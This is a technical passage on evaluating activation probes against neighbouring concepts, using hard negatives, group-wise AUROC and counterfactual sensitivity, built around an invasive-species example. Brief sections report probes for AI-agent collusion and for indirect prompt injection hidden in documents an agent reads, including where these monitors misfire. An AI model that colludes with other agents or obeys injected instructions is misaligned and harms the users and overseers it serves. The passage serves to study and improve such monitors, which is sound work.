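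These hard negatives exclude sibling concepts, because GPT-4o-mini had to reject any alternative meaning that overlapped with the target in meaning, context or usage during a checking step. Food webs, for example, share a context with invasive species, so they would not pass the check. The test can therefore reveal when a probe for invasive species fires on keywords, but not when it fires on ecology in general.

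The linear probes had a mean AUROC of 0.940 and the difference of means had 0.942. A bag-of-words classifier, which uses only word counts, had 0.914. These averages combine hard and ordinary negatives, so they don't show how often the probes fired on other senses of a word.

The bag of words may have done so well partly because GPT-4o-mini wrote the positives, while the ordinary negatives were answers from the Gemma models. "Written by GPT-4o-mini" was therefore a neighbour of every concept in the benchmark. Wu and colleagues note that the bag of words uses statistical biases in machine-written text. The hard negatives partly correct for this, because GPT-4o-mini wrote them too.

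### Leaving out a topic, scenario or source

Researchers can train a probe on all topics but one and test it on the topic left out, without writing new examples. This detects a probe that relies on details of particular topics, but it misses one that relies on a neighbouring concept that accompanies the target in every topic, as Azaria and Mitchell's truth classifiers showed.

In 2026, researchers used this method on probes for collusion in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. They had 200 prompts in matched pairs. Both prompts in a pair described the same scenario, but one instructed the model to collude with other AI agents and the other instructed it to act honestly. With ordinary cross-validation, where prompts from one scenario could appear in both training and test data, the AUROC was between 0.60 and 0.66, depending on the layer. When they held out each scenario in turn, it was between 0.55 and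 0.60 at seven of the nine layers and about 0.62 at the other two.

The direction of the change suggests that the probes relied slightly on the scenarios, but the evidence is weak. Each scenario had only four prompts, so its AUROC could take just five values, and the standard deviation across scenarios was about 0.35. With 50 scenarios, the average has a standard error of about 0.05, and the largest drop at any layer was 0.06.

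A more obvious clue was present in every scenario, so a probe could have used it even on scenarios left out of training. The instructions to collude named the option that the agent should push for, and the honest instructions did not. A classifier that used only word frequencies clearly separated the two kinds of prompt, even after the researchers removed the agents' names and cut the prompts to equal length. The label also measured the behaviour of interest only indirectly, because it recorded what the prompt told the model to do, whether or not the model did it.

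If an invasive-species probe is trained on zebra mussels, cane toads and kudzu, testing it on lionfish and Japanese knotweed would show whether it had memorised three names. The test would not detect a probe that responds to ecology in general, which would do just as well on lionfish as on mussels.

### Repeated rounds of attack

All the designs so far depend on someone thinking of the right neighbour. Another option is to have people search for examples that a trained model gets wrong, retrain the model and repeat. In *Adversarial NLI*, Nie, Williams and colleagues (2019) did three rounds of this for language inference. A writer received a passage and a label, such as "contradiction", and had to write a sentence that fit the label but that the model would misclassify. The writer saw the model's probabilities after each attempt and could try up to five times in the first round and ten in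 later rounds. Other people then checked the label of every sentence that had fooled the model.

This can uncover neighbours that nobody had thought of, particularly since the writers also explained why they thought the model had failed. For the invasive-species probe, a writer might discover that it fires on any passage with a Latin name. A language model could replace the writer at much lower cost, though it might reuse the same few tricks.

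The resulting examples are weak evidence of how often a model fails in general. BERT, the model targeted in the first round, scored 0% on that round's test set because the set contained only its errors. RoBERTa, a similar model trained on the same two standard datasets, scored 47.6%, where chance is 33%, so BERT's 0% partly reflected weaknesses specific to BERT.

*It Takes Two to Probe, Thousands to Retrieve* (2026) found a similar effect in image search. On one benchmark, models ranked the correct item above handwritten wrong ones for 69% to 80% of queries. Their success rate was 14 to 42 percentage points lower when the wrong items were ones the tested model had confused with the correct item.

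For this reason, Gardner and colleagues keep models out of the writing process, though they allow testing a few early edits on a model to see which kinds are worth making. Nie and colleagues instead switch at random among several versions of the model in later rounds. For probes, it is reasonable to combine these approaches by using the attacks to discover new neighbours, then building a new group of examples for each neighbour without looking at any probe's scores.

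### A test set for the invasive-species probe

The constructed test set below crosses the target concept with two things a probe might detect instead, ecology and a keyword. A passage is positive if it involves a real invasive species. The keyword probe fires on any word that begins with "invad" or "invas".

| Group | Two constructed passages | Target probe | Ecology probe | Keyword probe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
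| 1. Typical positives | "Invasive lionfish eat the young of native reef fish in the Caribbean." / "An invasive beetle is killing the ash trees that woodpeckers nest in." | fires | fires | fires |
| 2. Positives without the keyword | "Cane toads are breeding along the river in Queensland." / "Kudzu, brought from Japan, has smothered the native shrubs in this Georgia wood." | fires | fires | silent |
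| 3. Positives outside ecology | "Invoice: removal of invasive mussels from two intake pipes, £4,200." / "The judge ordered the landlord to pay for clearing the invasive knotweed." | fires | silent | fires |
| 4. Positives outside ecology, without the keyword | "Invoice: zebra mussels scraped off one hull, 14 hours." / "The house sale fell through when the surveyor found Japanese knotweed." | fires | silent | silent |
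| 5. Siblings | "Cane toads are breeding along the river in Peru." / "Owls eat the voles, and the voles eat the grass." | silent | fires | silent |
| 6. Siblings with the keyword | "Native ivy invades the clearing after an old tree falls." / "In Scotland, heather invades the bog as the peat dries." | silent | fires | fires |
| 7. Other senses of the keyword | "The surgeon suggested a less invasive operation on the knee." / "The invasion began at dawn, when troops landed on the beach." | silent | silent | fires |
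| 8. Unrelated passages | "The striker scored twice in the last ten minutes." / "Simmer the sauce until it coats the back of a spoon." | silent | silent | silent |

The original collection contained only passages like those in groups 1, 2 and 8, so an ecology probe could pass. On the full set, with equal numbers in each group, the ecology probe and the keyword probe are each right half the time, but they fail on different groups. A probe that fires on siblings but not on surgery is responding to ecology, while one that does the reverse is responding to the keyword.

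Group 6 is easy to leave out, but it reveals an error that the other negatives can't. Suppose a probe fires only when a passage is about ecology *and* contains the keyword. It correctly doesn't fire on the passages about owls, surgery and football, and its only false positives are the Group 6 passages about ivy and heather.

If the builders choose the stricter definition, under which a positive must be about invasion as a natural process, the invoices and legal cases become negatives. These negatives then test whether the probe fires on any mention of an invasive species. A probe that detects ecology would classify them correctly, so only groups 5 and 6 can still distinguish it from a probe that detects invasion.

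Two passages per group are enough to explain the design but not to test a probe. If a probe fires on none of 50 siblings, its true false-positive rate on such passages could still be as high as about 6% (with one-sided 95% confidence). Fifty passages in each of the eight groups make 400, less than half of what Gardner and colleagues' experts often produced in a week.

### Checking the labels

Label errors matter more in this kind of test set than in an ordinary one, because the examples lie close to the boundary. If 8% of the supposed siblings really involve an invasive species, a perfect probe will appear to have a false-positive rate of 8%. Grey squirrels are invasive in Britain and native in Ohio, so a passage about them that doesn't mention the place has no clear label. The builders also have to decide in advance how to handle sentences like "The survey found no invasive plants".

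In Nie and colleagues' data, the model disagreed with the writer's label in 18.5% of attempts, but the checkers confirmed a model error in only 9.5% of attempts, so about half of the apparent errors failed the check. Similarly, *It Takes Two to Probe, Thousands to Retrieve* reports that all three annotators agreed on only 51% to 64% of the answers that other models had picked out as wrong, depending on the model.

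Abdelwahab and colleagues had four people label samples for ambition and envy. Fleiss' kappa, which measures agreement among several people on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect, was 0.75 for both. They then removed the examples that people found uncertain, which left 360 of 397 for ambition and 471 of 500 for envy, and used the remaining examples to check the GPT-4o classifier that labelled the full datasets. The classifier agreed with the human labels on 98% of the ambition examples and 93% of the envy examples. Its accuracy could be much lower on borderline examples, which make up most of a set of close siblings. For such a set, it would be safer to have at least two people read every passage without seeing the probe's score.

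### Trying simple baselines first

A bag-of-words classifier trained on the original collection is an easy way to check whether the new set is difficult in the intended way. If the classifier separates the new positives from the new negatives, vocabulary alone is still enough to pass. The builders can also train a second classifier on part of the new set and test it on the rest. A high score would suggest that they introduced a new cue themselves, such as a favourite phrase in all the siblings.

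Other baselines leave out the part of the input that should decide the answer. In language inference, the task is to judge whether one sentence follows from another, which should require reading both. *Learning the Difference that Makes a Difference with Counterfactually-Augmented Data* reports that a classifier shown only the second sentence was right 69% of the time on a standard test set. When the researchers added pairs with revised first or second sentences and retrained the classifier on the combined data, its accuracy fell to 44%, because the revisions had removed most of the clues that let it guess.

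### Keeping the test set unseen

Builders usually train probes at many layers and keep the best. If they choose it by its score on the adversarial set, that score tends to be too high. Suppose probes at 32 layers all have a true AUROC of 0.67 against siblings, and each measurement has an independent error with a standard deviation of 0.05. The highest measured AUROC will then be about 0.77 on average. Real layers have similar activations, so their errors are not independent and the inflation would be smaller, but the chosen probe's score would still be inflated.

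The usual solution is to build two adversarial sets, one for choosing the layer, training method and threshold, and one to use once at the end. The final set should include neighbouring concepts that the first lacks, as well as different wording. If both sets cover only food webs and pollination, a probe tuned to reject those two subjects will pass the final test but may still fire on nutrient cycles.

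The test set should also come from different writers than the training data. Nie and colleagues kept all examples from some writers out of the training data. Models trained on all three rounds of data scored 3 to 5 points lower on test examples from these writers than on the test set as a whole. A BERT model trained on none of the rounds scored almost the same on both, 19.9% and 19.8%, so the new writers' examples were not simply harder. The trained models had probably learned something about how the writers in their training data wrote.

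## Measuring how much a probe responds to a neighbouring concept

A test set with separate groups is useful only if the results stay separate. If the builders pool all the negatives, each group counts only in proportion to its size. With siblings as 1% of the negatives, the constructed invasive-species probe's AUROCs against unrelated passages and siblings combine to

0.99 × 1.000 + 0.01 × 0.673 = 0.997

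Suppose someone runs the same probe on 1,000 passages from an ecology magazine, 50 of them about invasive species. At its threshold of 20, the probe fires on nearly all 50 and on 99.4% of the other 950, which makes about 944 false alarms. Its precision, the share of alarms that are correct, is about 5%.

Precision depends on how common the target is. If 500 of the 1,000 passages were about invasive species, precision would be about 50%, while the false-positive rate on siblings would still be 99.4%. So builders should report the false-positive rate, like the AUROC, separately for each group of negatives.

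### Scores for each group

Borkan, Dixon and colleagues (2019), in *Nuanced Metrics for Measuring Unintended Bias with Real Data for Text Classification*, developed group-wise AUROCs for classifiers of toxic online comments. These classifiers often fired on harmless comments that mentioned frequently attacked groups of people. One of their test sets had 77,000 template sentences, half of them toxic, built around 50 identity terms. For each term, they compared different pairs of sentence groups.

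An early version of a public toxicity classifier shows why one comparison isn't enough. Among sentences containing the word "homosexual", toxic ones scored above non-toxic ones 98% of the time (an AUROC of 0.98). But when only the non-toxic sentences contained the word, the AUROC was 0.43, so the non-toxic sentence usually scored higher. When only the toxic sentences contained it, the AUROC was 1.00. The word itself raised the score by about as much as toxicity did. In a later version, trained on extra data to reduce this bias, the 0.43 rose to 0.91.

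A separate, higher threshold for sentences with the word "homosexual" would have fixed most of the toxicity classifier's errors, but no threshold would fix the ecology probe, because its ranking is poor *within* the ecology passages. Keeping its false-positive rate on siblings down to 1% takes a threshold of about 50.7, at which it fires on only 4.5% of the positives.

An AUROC also doesn't change if a shift in scores is too small to put any negative above a positive. Borkan and colleagues measure such shifts with the average equality gap. For siblings, this is the probability that a random sibling scores above a random unrelated negative, minus one half. It is 0 if the two groups score alike and 0.5 if every sibling scores above every unrelated negative. In one of their simulations of a small shift, the AUROCs were all at least 0.99 but the gap was 0.42.

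### A recent case with injection probes

Kale and Vishwanath (2026), in *Prompt-Injection Probes Learn the Conversation, Not Just the Injection*, report results by group for probes that guard AI agents against indirect prompt injection. In this attack, someone hides instructions in a document the agent will read, such as an email or a web page. A probe checks the agent's activations after each document and sends suspicious cases to a slower second check.

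The standard test takes its negatives from other moments in the same attacked conversations. On six open models, probes trained in the usual way had AUROCs between 0.97 and 1.00 on this test. Without using the activations, a classifier given only seven numbers about the conversation, such as the message count so far and the length of the latest document, reached 0.96 to 0.98 in the applications it was trained on.

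Kale and Vishwanath then built groups of harmless cases at the same moments as the attacks. In applications seen during training, with the threshold at a probability of 0.5, the median probe flagged:

- 80% of "clean twins", the same point in the same task with no injected text
- 98% of look-alikes, which put a harmless notice in the attack's formatting
- 90% of harmless instructions to a human reader, such as a request to bring a laptop to a workshop

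The median AUROC for attacks against their clean twins was 0.87, so the probes were detecting something about the injection. But they also scored most of the twins above the threshold.

Kale and Vishwanath assumed that 1% of the documents carried an attack. At that rate, the median probe would send 315,000 of every million documents to the second check. Only 10,000 of the million would carry attacks, so at most about 3% of those alarms could be correct.

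A stricter threshold, set to flag 1% of normal documents from the training applications, cut the share of look-alikes flagged from 98% to 22%, and the probes still caught 79% of the attacks that had fooled the agent. A false-positive rate for a group therefore means little without the threshold that produced it. Even a low rate at a strict threshold doesn't show that the probe ignores the neighbouring concept, which may still raise the score to just below the threshold.

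### Holding the target fixed

Siblings usually differ from positives in many ways besides the target, so a group-wise score can't isolate the effect of one neighbour. That requires comparing cases where the target is the same and the neighbour differs. *From Isolation to Entanglement* (2025) does this with generated sentences labelled for four concepts (voice, tense, sentiment and domain), and the researchers control how those concepts correlate. Klein uses real texts and measures the effect in three ways.

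As before, let T be 1 if the target is present and 0 if not, and let N do the same for the neighbour.

*Leakage* asks whether the score separates texts with the neighbour from texts without it when T is fixed. If A₁ is the AUROC for N among the positives and A₀ is the AUROC for N among the negatives, then

leakage = ½ ( |A₁ − 0.5| + |A₀ − 0.5| )

This is the average size of Borkan and colleagues' two equality gaps, one for positives and one for negatives.

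The *conflict AUROC* is the AUROC for the target, computed only on texts where T and N differ, which are positives without the neighbour and negatives with it. The toxicity classifier's 0.43 came from this comparison.

*Counterfactual sensitivity* uses edits that change the neighbour and leave the target alone:

sensitivity = (average change in score when N is edited) / (average score at T = 1 − average score at T = 0)

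The averages in the denominator come from data in which T and N are uncorrelated. The sensitivity is positive when the score rises as N changes to the value that went with the target in training. A sensitivity of 1 means that changing the neighbour moves the score as much as changing the target would.

The three measures can disagree, as some noise-free scores show.

| Score | Leakage | Conflict AUROC | Sensitivity |
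|---|---|---|---|
| T | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| T + 0.8N | 0.5 | 1 | 0.8 |
| T + 1.2N | 0.5 | 0 | 1.2 |
| −N | 0.5 | 1 | undefined |

Leakage shows whether the neighbour affects the score, but without noise even the smallest effect puts it at its maximum. The conflict AUROC changes only when the neighbour outweighs the target. It is also perfect for −N, a score that contains no information about the target, because in conflicting texts the neighbour is absent exactly when the target is present. Klein therefore calls it a stress test rather than a measure of validity. Only the sensitivity gives the size of the effect, but measuring it requires edited texts, which take the most work to produce.

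### Klein's experiments

Klein tested four pairs of target and neighbour. In the restaurant reviews in CEBaB, the target was the reviewer's opinion of the service and the neighbour was their opinion of the food. In biographies of surgeons and nurses, the target was profession and the neighbour was gender. In short Amazon reviews, the target was negative sentiment and the neighbour was either negation ("not", "never") or the first person ("I", "my").

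For each pair, Klein varied how often the target and neighbour agreed in the training data. The share of positives that have the neighbour, ρ, equals the share of negatives that lack it. At ρ = 0.5 the two concepts are uncorrelated, and at ρ = 0.9 they agree in 90% of examples.

The probes used activations from Qwen2.5-7B and Gemma-2-9B, averaged over all tokens, at seven depths. At each depth, Klein fitted ten linear probes. One used the difference of means, five used logistic regression with different strengths of regularisation, and four used versions of partial least squares, another way to find directions that vary with the label. This gave 70 standard probes for each setting and model, each trained on three samples of 2,000 texts.

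The edits need checking because an edit to the food sentence might also change what a reader thinks of the service. Crowd workers had written the CEBaB edits for an earlier study. A language model made the others, swapping names and pronouns in the biographies and replacing phrases in the Amazon reviews ("doesn't work" became "fails"). Two language models then judged each edit without being told which text was the original or which attribute was supposed to change, and Klein kept only the edits that both accepted. They accepted 93% of the gender edits, 68% of the first-person edits, 58% of the negation edits and 41% of the food edits. Klein also made placebo edits, which replaced neutral words with synonyms, to measure how much the score moves when nothing relevant changes. The median placebo effect was between 0.01 and 0.06.

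On CEBaB, Klein could compare the judges with human labels. Of the edits that both judges accepted, 94% were correct, up from 83% before filtering. The filter also removed half of the correct edits, so the surviving edits may not be typical.

The next table covers probes trained at ρ = 0.9 whose AUROC was statistically equivalent to the best probe's, with a margin of 0.01. The best AUROCs ranged from 0.966 to 0.998.

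| Target / neighbour | Qwen: equivalent probes | Their sensitivity | Gemma: equivalent probes | Their sensitivity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Service / food | 9 | 0.54–0.83 | 8 | 0.25–0.63 |
| Occupation / gender | 65 | 0.09–0.42 | 61 | 0.11–0.33 |
| Sentiment / negation | 45 | 0.03–0.12 | 60 | 0.02–0.11 |
| Sentiment / first person | 27 | 0.11–0.22 | 49 | 0.06–0.25 |

Rewriting only what a review says about the food moved the "service" score up to 83% of the way from one class to the other. The ordinary AUROC would not have revealed this or helped anyone choose a better probe from the list.

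Nor was a higher AUROC a consistent sign of either more or less sensitivity. Among probes within 0.05 of the best, the rank correlation between AUROC and sensitivity was −0.61 for service and food on Gemma, so the more accurate probes were less sensitive. For occupation and gender on the same model it was +0.38, the other way round. (Many of these probes differ only in their regularisation, so the exact values deserve less trust than the change of sign.)

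Probes with similar AUROC and similar responses to the target concept can still differ widely in how much they respond to a neighbouring one. On CEBaB, every probe within 0.01 of the best AUROC responded to edits of the *service* sentiment at close to full strength, with values between 0.84 and 1.19. Their sensitivity to *food* sentiment ranged from −0.10 to 0.89. In Campbell and Fiske's terms, the probes all had good convergent evidence, but their discriminant evidence varied widely.

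### Correlated data and overlapping directions

The difference-of-means probe shows where the sensitivity can come from. Suppose the target moves the activation by a vector *u* and the neighbour moves it by *v*. The neighbour is present in a share ρ of the positives and 1 − ρ of the negatives, so the difference of means is

w = u + (2ρ − 1)v

Editing the neighbour changes the score by w·v, and changing the target changes it by w·u. The sensitivity is the first divided by the second. If *u* and *v* are equally long and the cosine of the angle between them is k, this comes to

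sensitivity = (k + c) / (1 + ck), where c = 2ρ − 1

When the two directions are at right angles (k = 0), the sensitivity is c, which is 0.8 at ρ = 0.9 and 0 at ρ = 0.5. This sensitivity comes from the training data, and balancing the data removes it. When the data is balanced (c = 0), the sensitivity is k. This remaining sensitivity comes from the network, because a probe that points along the target's direction also points partly along the neighbour's.

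In Klein's simulated activations with no overlap, the sensitivity rose from about 0 at ρ = 0.5 to about 0.75 at 0.9 for all the standard methods, close to the 0.8 given by the formula. When the training data was balanced and the overlap increased, the sensitivity rose by 0.83 to 0.87, but the AUROC of the standard probes, which is the usual test, changed by at most 0.03.

On the real models, balancing the training data removed most of the consistent shift. The most accurate probes then had sensitivities within 0.08 of zero for gender and both Amazon neighbours, and between 0.02 and 0.28 in the service and food setting on Qwen. In that setting the two concepts' directions had cosines between 0.65 and 0.83, and this geometry predicted the sensitivity of the difference-of-means probes with an average error of 0.11. The overlap affected logistic regression much less. Its sensitivity on balanced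 data was 0.13 on Qwen and about zero on Gemma, presumably because it can tilt away from the neighbour's direction, as Marks and Tegmark described.

An average near zero can hide large changes in opposite directions. On Qwen, with balanced CEBaB data, the median probe had an average sensitivity of 0.07, or 0.25 when the sign of each change is ignored. Placebo edits gave 0.06, but they changed less of the text than the human rewrites did, so the size of the edit may explain some of the difference.

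Comparing the two Amazon neighbours helps separate a natural association from one created by the training sample. In ordinary reviews, negation appears in 64% of negative reviews and 30% of positive ones, while the first person is about equally common in both. Yet at ρ = 0.9 the median sensitivity was higher for the first person (0.12 to 0.17) than for negation (0.05 to 0.06). A neighbour with no natural connection to the target can therefore affect a probe as much as one with an obvious connection, if the two happen to agree in the training data. For the invasive-species collection, this is a reason to check mundane differences between passages, such as source or length, as well as ecology.

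### Choosing a less sensitive probe

Builders can use these measures to choose among probes before the final test. Klein compared the usual method, choosing the probe with the highest AUROC on development data, with choosing the one with the highest conflict AUROC on the same data. Using conflict AUROC requires labels for the neighbour but no edited texts. Klein then repeated the selection with 35 more candidates, trained after removing the neighbour's direction from the activations ("erased" probes). All were trained at ρ = 0.9, and the table gives their sensitivity on the test data.

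| Target / neighbour | Model | Highest AUROC | Highest conflict AUROC | The same, with erased probes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Service / food | Qwen | 0.69 | 0.54 | 0.34 |
| | Gemma | 0.41 | 0.26 | 0.11 |
| Occupation / gender | Qwen | 0.22 | 0.13 | 0.03 |
| | Gemma | 0.24 | 0.14 | 0.02 |
| Sentiment / negation | Qwen | 0.04 | 0.04 | 0.00 |
| | Gemma | 0.04 | 0.03 | 0.00 |
| Sentiment / first person | Qwen | 0.17 | 0.11 | 0.07 |
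| | Gemma | 0.10 | 0.08 | 0.04 |

The average loss of AUROC was at most 0.012 without the erased probes and 0.007 with them. Some loss is expected, since the neighbouring concept does help on test data with the same correlation. Choosing the probe with the lowest leakage was less reliable, and for negation it made the sensitivity slightly worse.

These improvements take little off the ordinary AUROC, but the remaining sensitivity of 0.34 for food on Qwen is still a third of the distance between the classes. The gains were also smaller relative to the loss in ordinary AUROC in a fifth setting, which Klein reports separately, where the target was toxicity and the neighbour was a mention of Muslims or LGBTQ people. At ρ = 0.9, the most accurate probes all had conflict AUROCs below 0.5, so they tended to rank harmless comments about these groups above toxic comments that didn't mention them,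 much as the old toxicity classifier had. With activations from the last token of each comment on Qwen, choosing the probe by conflict AUROC cut the sensitivity from 0.67 to 0.09 but lowered the ordinary AUROC by 0.156.

The biggest uncertainty in the study is the quality of the edits. Two language models that had taken no part in the editing or judging read 50 of the accepted negation edits and rated 12% and 22% of them as wrong, mostly because the edit had weakened the opinion. No new human annotators checked them. On CEBaB, the size of the effect depends on whether rejected edits are included. For the most accurate probes across both models, it ranged from 0.41 to 1.15 on all the edits and from 0.26 to 0.89 on the accepted ones. The ranking of the probes barely changed, so the comparison between probes is more reliable than any single value.

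Klein built the training correlations by resampling. A correlation of ρ = 0.9 is close to reality for surgeons and nurses, since 85% of the surgeons in the data are men and 91% of the nurses are women, but it is artificial for the first person. The study covers only two models, with 7 and 9 billion parameters, and none of the neighbouring concepts it tests is a superclass of the target.

### Replacing the background of an image

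In images, the neighbouring concept is often the background, which researchers can replace without changing the object. *Probing the Probes* did this for 148 kinds of object, including cars, dogs and buildings, using probes on ResNet-50. Each probe was trained on 50 positive and 50 negative images. The paper measured accuracy on ordinary test images, then again after replacing the backgrounds with random ones that did not contain the target.

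They compared five ways to train a probe: logistic regression, the difference of means, a "segmentation" probe that learns to mark where in the image the object is, and two combinations of logistic regression and segmentation. The "mixed" probe averages the two directions, while the "joint" probe is trained for both aims at once. The last column gives the share of the evidence for "present" that came from the object's own part of the image.

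| Probe | Ordinary images | Random backgrounds | Evidence on the object |
|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression | 82.9% | 55.1% | 16.1% |
| Difference of means | 80.4% | 53.5% | 14.3% |
| Segmentation | 63.3% | 59.0% | 23.1% |
| Mixed | 83.1% | 57.1% | 19.3% |
| Joint | 81.5% | 54.4% | 14.7% |

Chance is 50%, so the standard probes lost most of their advantage over guessing. Forcing each probe to use the same weights at every position in the image helped a little. With this constraint, logistic regression reached 84.8% on ordinary images and 57.1% on random backgrounds, and segmentation reached 72.8% and 60.7%.

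The drop can't all be attributed to reliance on the background, because an object pasted onto a random scene makes a strange image, and the network may represent the object itself less clearly there. Even the segmentation probe, designed to ignore the background, reached only about 60%, and its drop was small partly because it started low. It is fairer to compare the probes with each other on the same altered images, where they differ by a few percentage points.

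The share of evidence on the object has a similar problem. If an object fills 15% of an image and the probe spreads its evidence evenly, the share is 15%, so it should be reported with the object's size. The paper's other score, for robustness to changes such as flipping the image or replacing the background, compares the direction of the change in the activation with the probe direction. All the probes scored above 0.9 out of 1, but activations have so many entries that even two unrelated directions are nearly at right angles. Klein's sensitivity is easier to interpret because it relates the change to the gap between the classes, which this score doesn't do.

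In one experiment, *Probing the Probes* trained a second probe for each object on the first probe's mistakes. The positives were 50 images that lacked the object but made the first probe fire, and the negatives were ordinary ones. Although none of its training images contained the object, the second probe classified 74% of the ordinary test images correctly, compared with 81% for the first. The average cosine between the two probes' directions was 0.62, higher than for pairs of closely related real concepts such as sink and toilet (0.44).

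The false positives suggested that the building probe responded to sky, the car probe to roads, and the dog probe to features of other animals. Maps of where the evidence came from showed that the building probe often relied on the upper corners of the image, perhaps because they indicated that the photograph was taken outdoors.

The researchers conclude that much of a normal probe's accuracy comes from such correlations. The experiment supports this less directly than it appears to, because they chose the false positives for making the first probe fire, so a probe trained on them was bound to resemble the first one to some extent. A feature that dogs share with other animals is also arguably part of what makes something look like a dog. "Animal" is a strict superclass of "dog", while sky is only the usual context of a building. Random backgrounds can therefore expose the building probe's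 reliance on sky, but exposing the dog probe's reliance on "animal" requires pictures of other animals, such as cats.

### Which measure answers which question

The measures give the following results for the invasive-species probe. The last two rows need positives from outside ecology, such as the invoice for removing zebra mussels, so they apply only if ecology is the target's usual context.

| Question | Measure | What it requires | Constructed probe |
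|---|---|---|---|
| Can the probe tell the target from its siblings? | AUROC against siblings alone | Labelled siblings | 0.67 |
| How often will a sibling cause a false alarm? | False-positive rate on siblings | Labelled siblings and a fixed threshold | 99.4% |
| Does ecology raise the score of a negative? | Equality gap between siblings and unrelated passages | Labelled siblings and unrelated passages | 0.5, the maximum |
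| Which counts for more when the two disagree? | Conflict AUROC | Positives outside ecology, and siblings | 0.0002 |
| How far does ecology alone move the score? | Counterfactual sensitivity | Edits that change only ecology | 9 |

The sensitivity of 9 is the ratio of ecology's 36 points to the target's 4 in the worked example.

Running a monitor mainly requires knowing the false-positive rates and estimating how common each group will be in real traffic. To support a claim that a direction represents invasive species, researchers need to measure the probe's sensitivity to ecology, because a high threshold can keep false alarms rare even when ecology accounts for most of the score. If every passage about invasive species is also about ecology, the probe's builders can still rewrite a football report as a passage about owls and voles, rewrite that passage to be about an invasive predator, and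 compare how much the score changes at each step.

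## Retraining a probe that fires on the neighbouring concept

The obvious way to fix a probe that fires on 99.4% of siblings is to add siblings to its training negatives. In the worked example, the topic of ecology moves an activation by 6u, and invasive species moves it by a further 2v. If passages on food webs and pollination replace all the negatives on sport, finance and cooking, the ecology component cancels, leaving w = 2v.

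The AUROC against siblings rises from 0.67 to 0.92, but the AUROC against unrelated passages falls from about 1.000 to 0.92. Without any weight on ecology, both kinds of negative score 0 on average, while positives score 4. With the threshold at 2, halfway between these averages, the probe fires on 16% of each kind of negative and misses 16% of the positives.

On a million unrelated passages, the old probe would raise about 800 false alarms and the new one about 159,000, which is a serious drawback for a monitor that reads general text.

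### Keeping ecology as evidence

Ecological content is useful evidence that a passage is not about football, and a two-stage rule keeps that evidence. The builders train one probe on ecology passages of all kinds against unrelated passages and another on the target against its siblings, and they raise an alarm only when both fire. In the example, the ecology probe can read *u* with a threshold of 3, and the target probe is 2v with a threshold of 2. An unrelated passage then sets off an alarm only 0.02% of the time.

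A single probe can do nearly as well if it is trained on both kinds of negative in the right proportions. With equal numbers of siblings and unrelated passages, the difference of means is w = 3u + 2v, and a probe with its threshold midway between the class averages still fires on 76% of siblings. With five siblings for every unrelated passage, the difference of means is w = u + 2v. In the table, that probe's threshold is 8, halfway between the average scores of siblings and positives.

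| Probe | Positives about ecology | Siblings | Unrelated passages | Positives outside ecology |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original, 6u + 2v | 99.9% | 99.4% | 0.1% | 0.6% |
| Siblings as the only negatives, 2v | 84% | 16% | 16% | 84% |
| Two-stage rule | 84% | 16% | 0.02% | 0.1% |
| One probe, five siblings to one unrelated, u + 2v | 81% | 19% | 0.02% | 4% |

*Share of constructed passages on which each probe fires.*

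Neither remedy lowers the 16% error in separating the target from its siblings, which comes from the target's weak signal. Both remedies suit a neighbouring concept that is a strict superclass of the target, so that every positive is about ecology. If the target also includes invoices for removing zebra mussels, the two-stage rule rejects almost all of them, and only the probe trained without unrelated negatives finds most of them (last column).

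### Siblings the probe has not seen

A low false-positive rate on new passages about food webs and pollination is only weak evidence that the probe won't fire on other sibling concepts. The direction *v* captures whatever distinguishes invasive species from those two subjects, which could include spreading fast and doing damage, as native locusts also do.

Suppose passages on locusts have a component of 1.5 along *v*, while passages on invasive species have 2. The locust passages' average score is 2 × 1.5 = 3, above the threshold of 2, so the probe fires on about 69% of them. Its AUROC is 0.64 against locust passages but still 0.92 against passages on food webs and pollination.

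The final test therefore needs siblings held out as whole concepts. If locusts are held out, for example, the training data can't include any passage on locusts. If the builders have ten siblings, they can train on nine, test on the tenth and rotate. They should look at the worst result as well as the average, because nine siblings at 16% and one at 69% average to 21%, which hides the 69%. Once the builders add locusts to the training negatives to fix the problem, they need another unseen sibling for the final test.

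*Retrieval is Enough* (2026) sensibly reports detection scores against hard negatives alone as well as against all negatives, but it has only two to eight hard negatives for each concept. This makes the hard-negative scores unreliable, because a single misranked passage could change a concept's score considerably.

### Balancing and reweighting

When ecology is only the target's usual context, the builders can instead remove its correlation with the target in the training data. They label every training passage for both concepts, sort the passages into the four possible groups, and collect or weight passages until the groups count equally. Suppose that of 1,000 passages, 450 contain both concepts, 450 contain neither, and 50 contain each concept alone. Giving each passage in the large groups a weight of 0.56 and each passage in the small groups a weight of 5 makes every group count as about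 250 passages.

After reweighting, the difference of means contains only the target's own direction. But reweighting adds no information. Averages that depend heavily on 100 passages are about as uncertain as averages over 360 equally weighted passages, so it is better to collect more of the rare combinations. Even with balanced data, the probe stays somewhat sensitive to the neighbouring concept where the network's directions for the two concepts overlap, as Klein found for restaurant service and food.

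As with test sets, no weighting can balance a strict superclass, because the group of positives outside ecology is empty.

Balancing the neighbour is also different from having equal numbers of positives and negatives. In *Training Reliable Activation Probes With a Handful of Positive Examples*, Tyagi and Heimersheim (2025) trained probes for spam and honesty. With one to ten positives, using many negatives worked better on average than cutting the negatives down to match. So builders who have only a few passages on invaders don't need to throw away siblings to even up the classes.

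### Weighting the worst-performing group

Another remedy is to minimise the error on the group with the highest error, instead of the average error. After each round of training, the builders measure the loss on positives, siblings and unrelated passages separately, increase the weight of the group with the highest loss, and train again. This method requires group labels, but the groups don't have to be the same size. It also depends heavily on correct labels, because a group with many mislabelled passages will keep a high loss, and the builders will keep increasing its weight.

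In the worked example, the method returns the same probe as training with siblings alone, which still gives false alarms on 16% of football reports. Positives and siblings are the hardest groups to separate, and any weight on *u* adds noise to that comparison. The lowest possible worst-group error is 16%, and only the direction 2v achieves it. Reducing the false alarms on football reports would make the probe more useful, but it wouldn't lower the worst-group error.

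Someone running a monitor may want nearly the reverse. When choosing thresholds for the Gemini probes, Kramár and colleagues gave a weight of 50 to false alarms on ordinary traffic, 5 to missed attacks, and 2 to false alarms on harmless requests that resemble attacks. They reasoned that the probes should almost never flag ordinary requests, but that occasionally flagging a close neighbour is acceptable.

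### Removing the neighbour's direction

Erasure methods edit the activations before the probe is trained. Iterative nullspace projection (INLP), which Shauli Ravfogel and colleagues introduced in 2020, trains a linear classifier to detect the neighbouring concept, then deletes from every activation the direction that classifier uses. It repeats this with new classifiers until a linear classifier can no longer detect the neighbouring concept. Each round deletes another direction, which may also carry information about the target concept.

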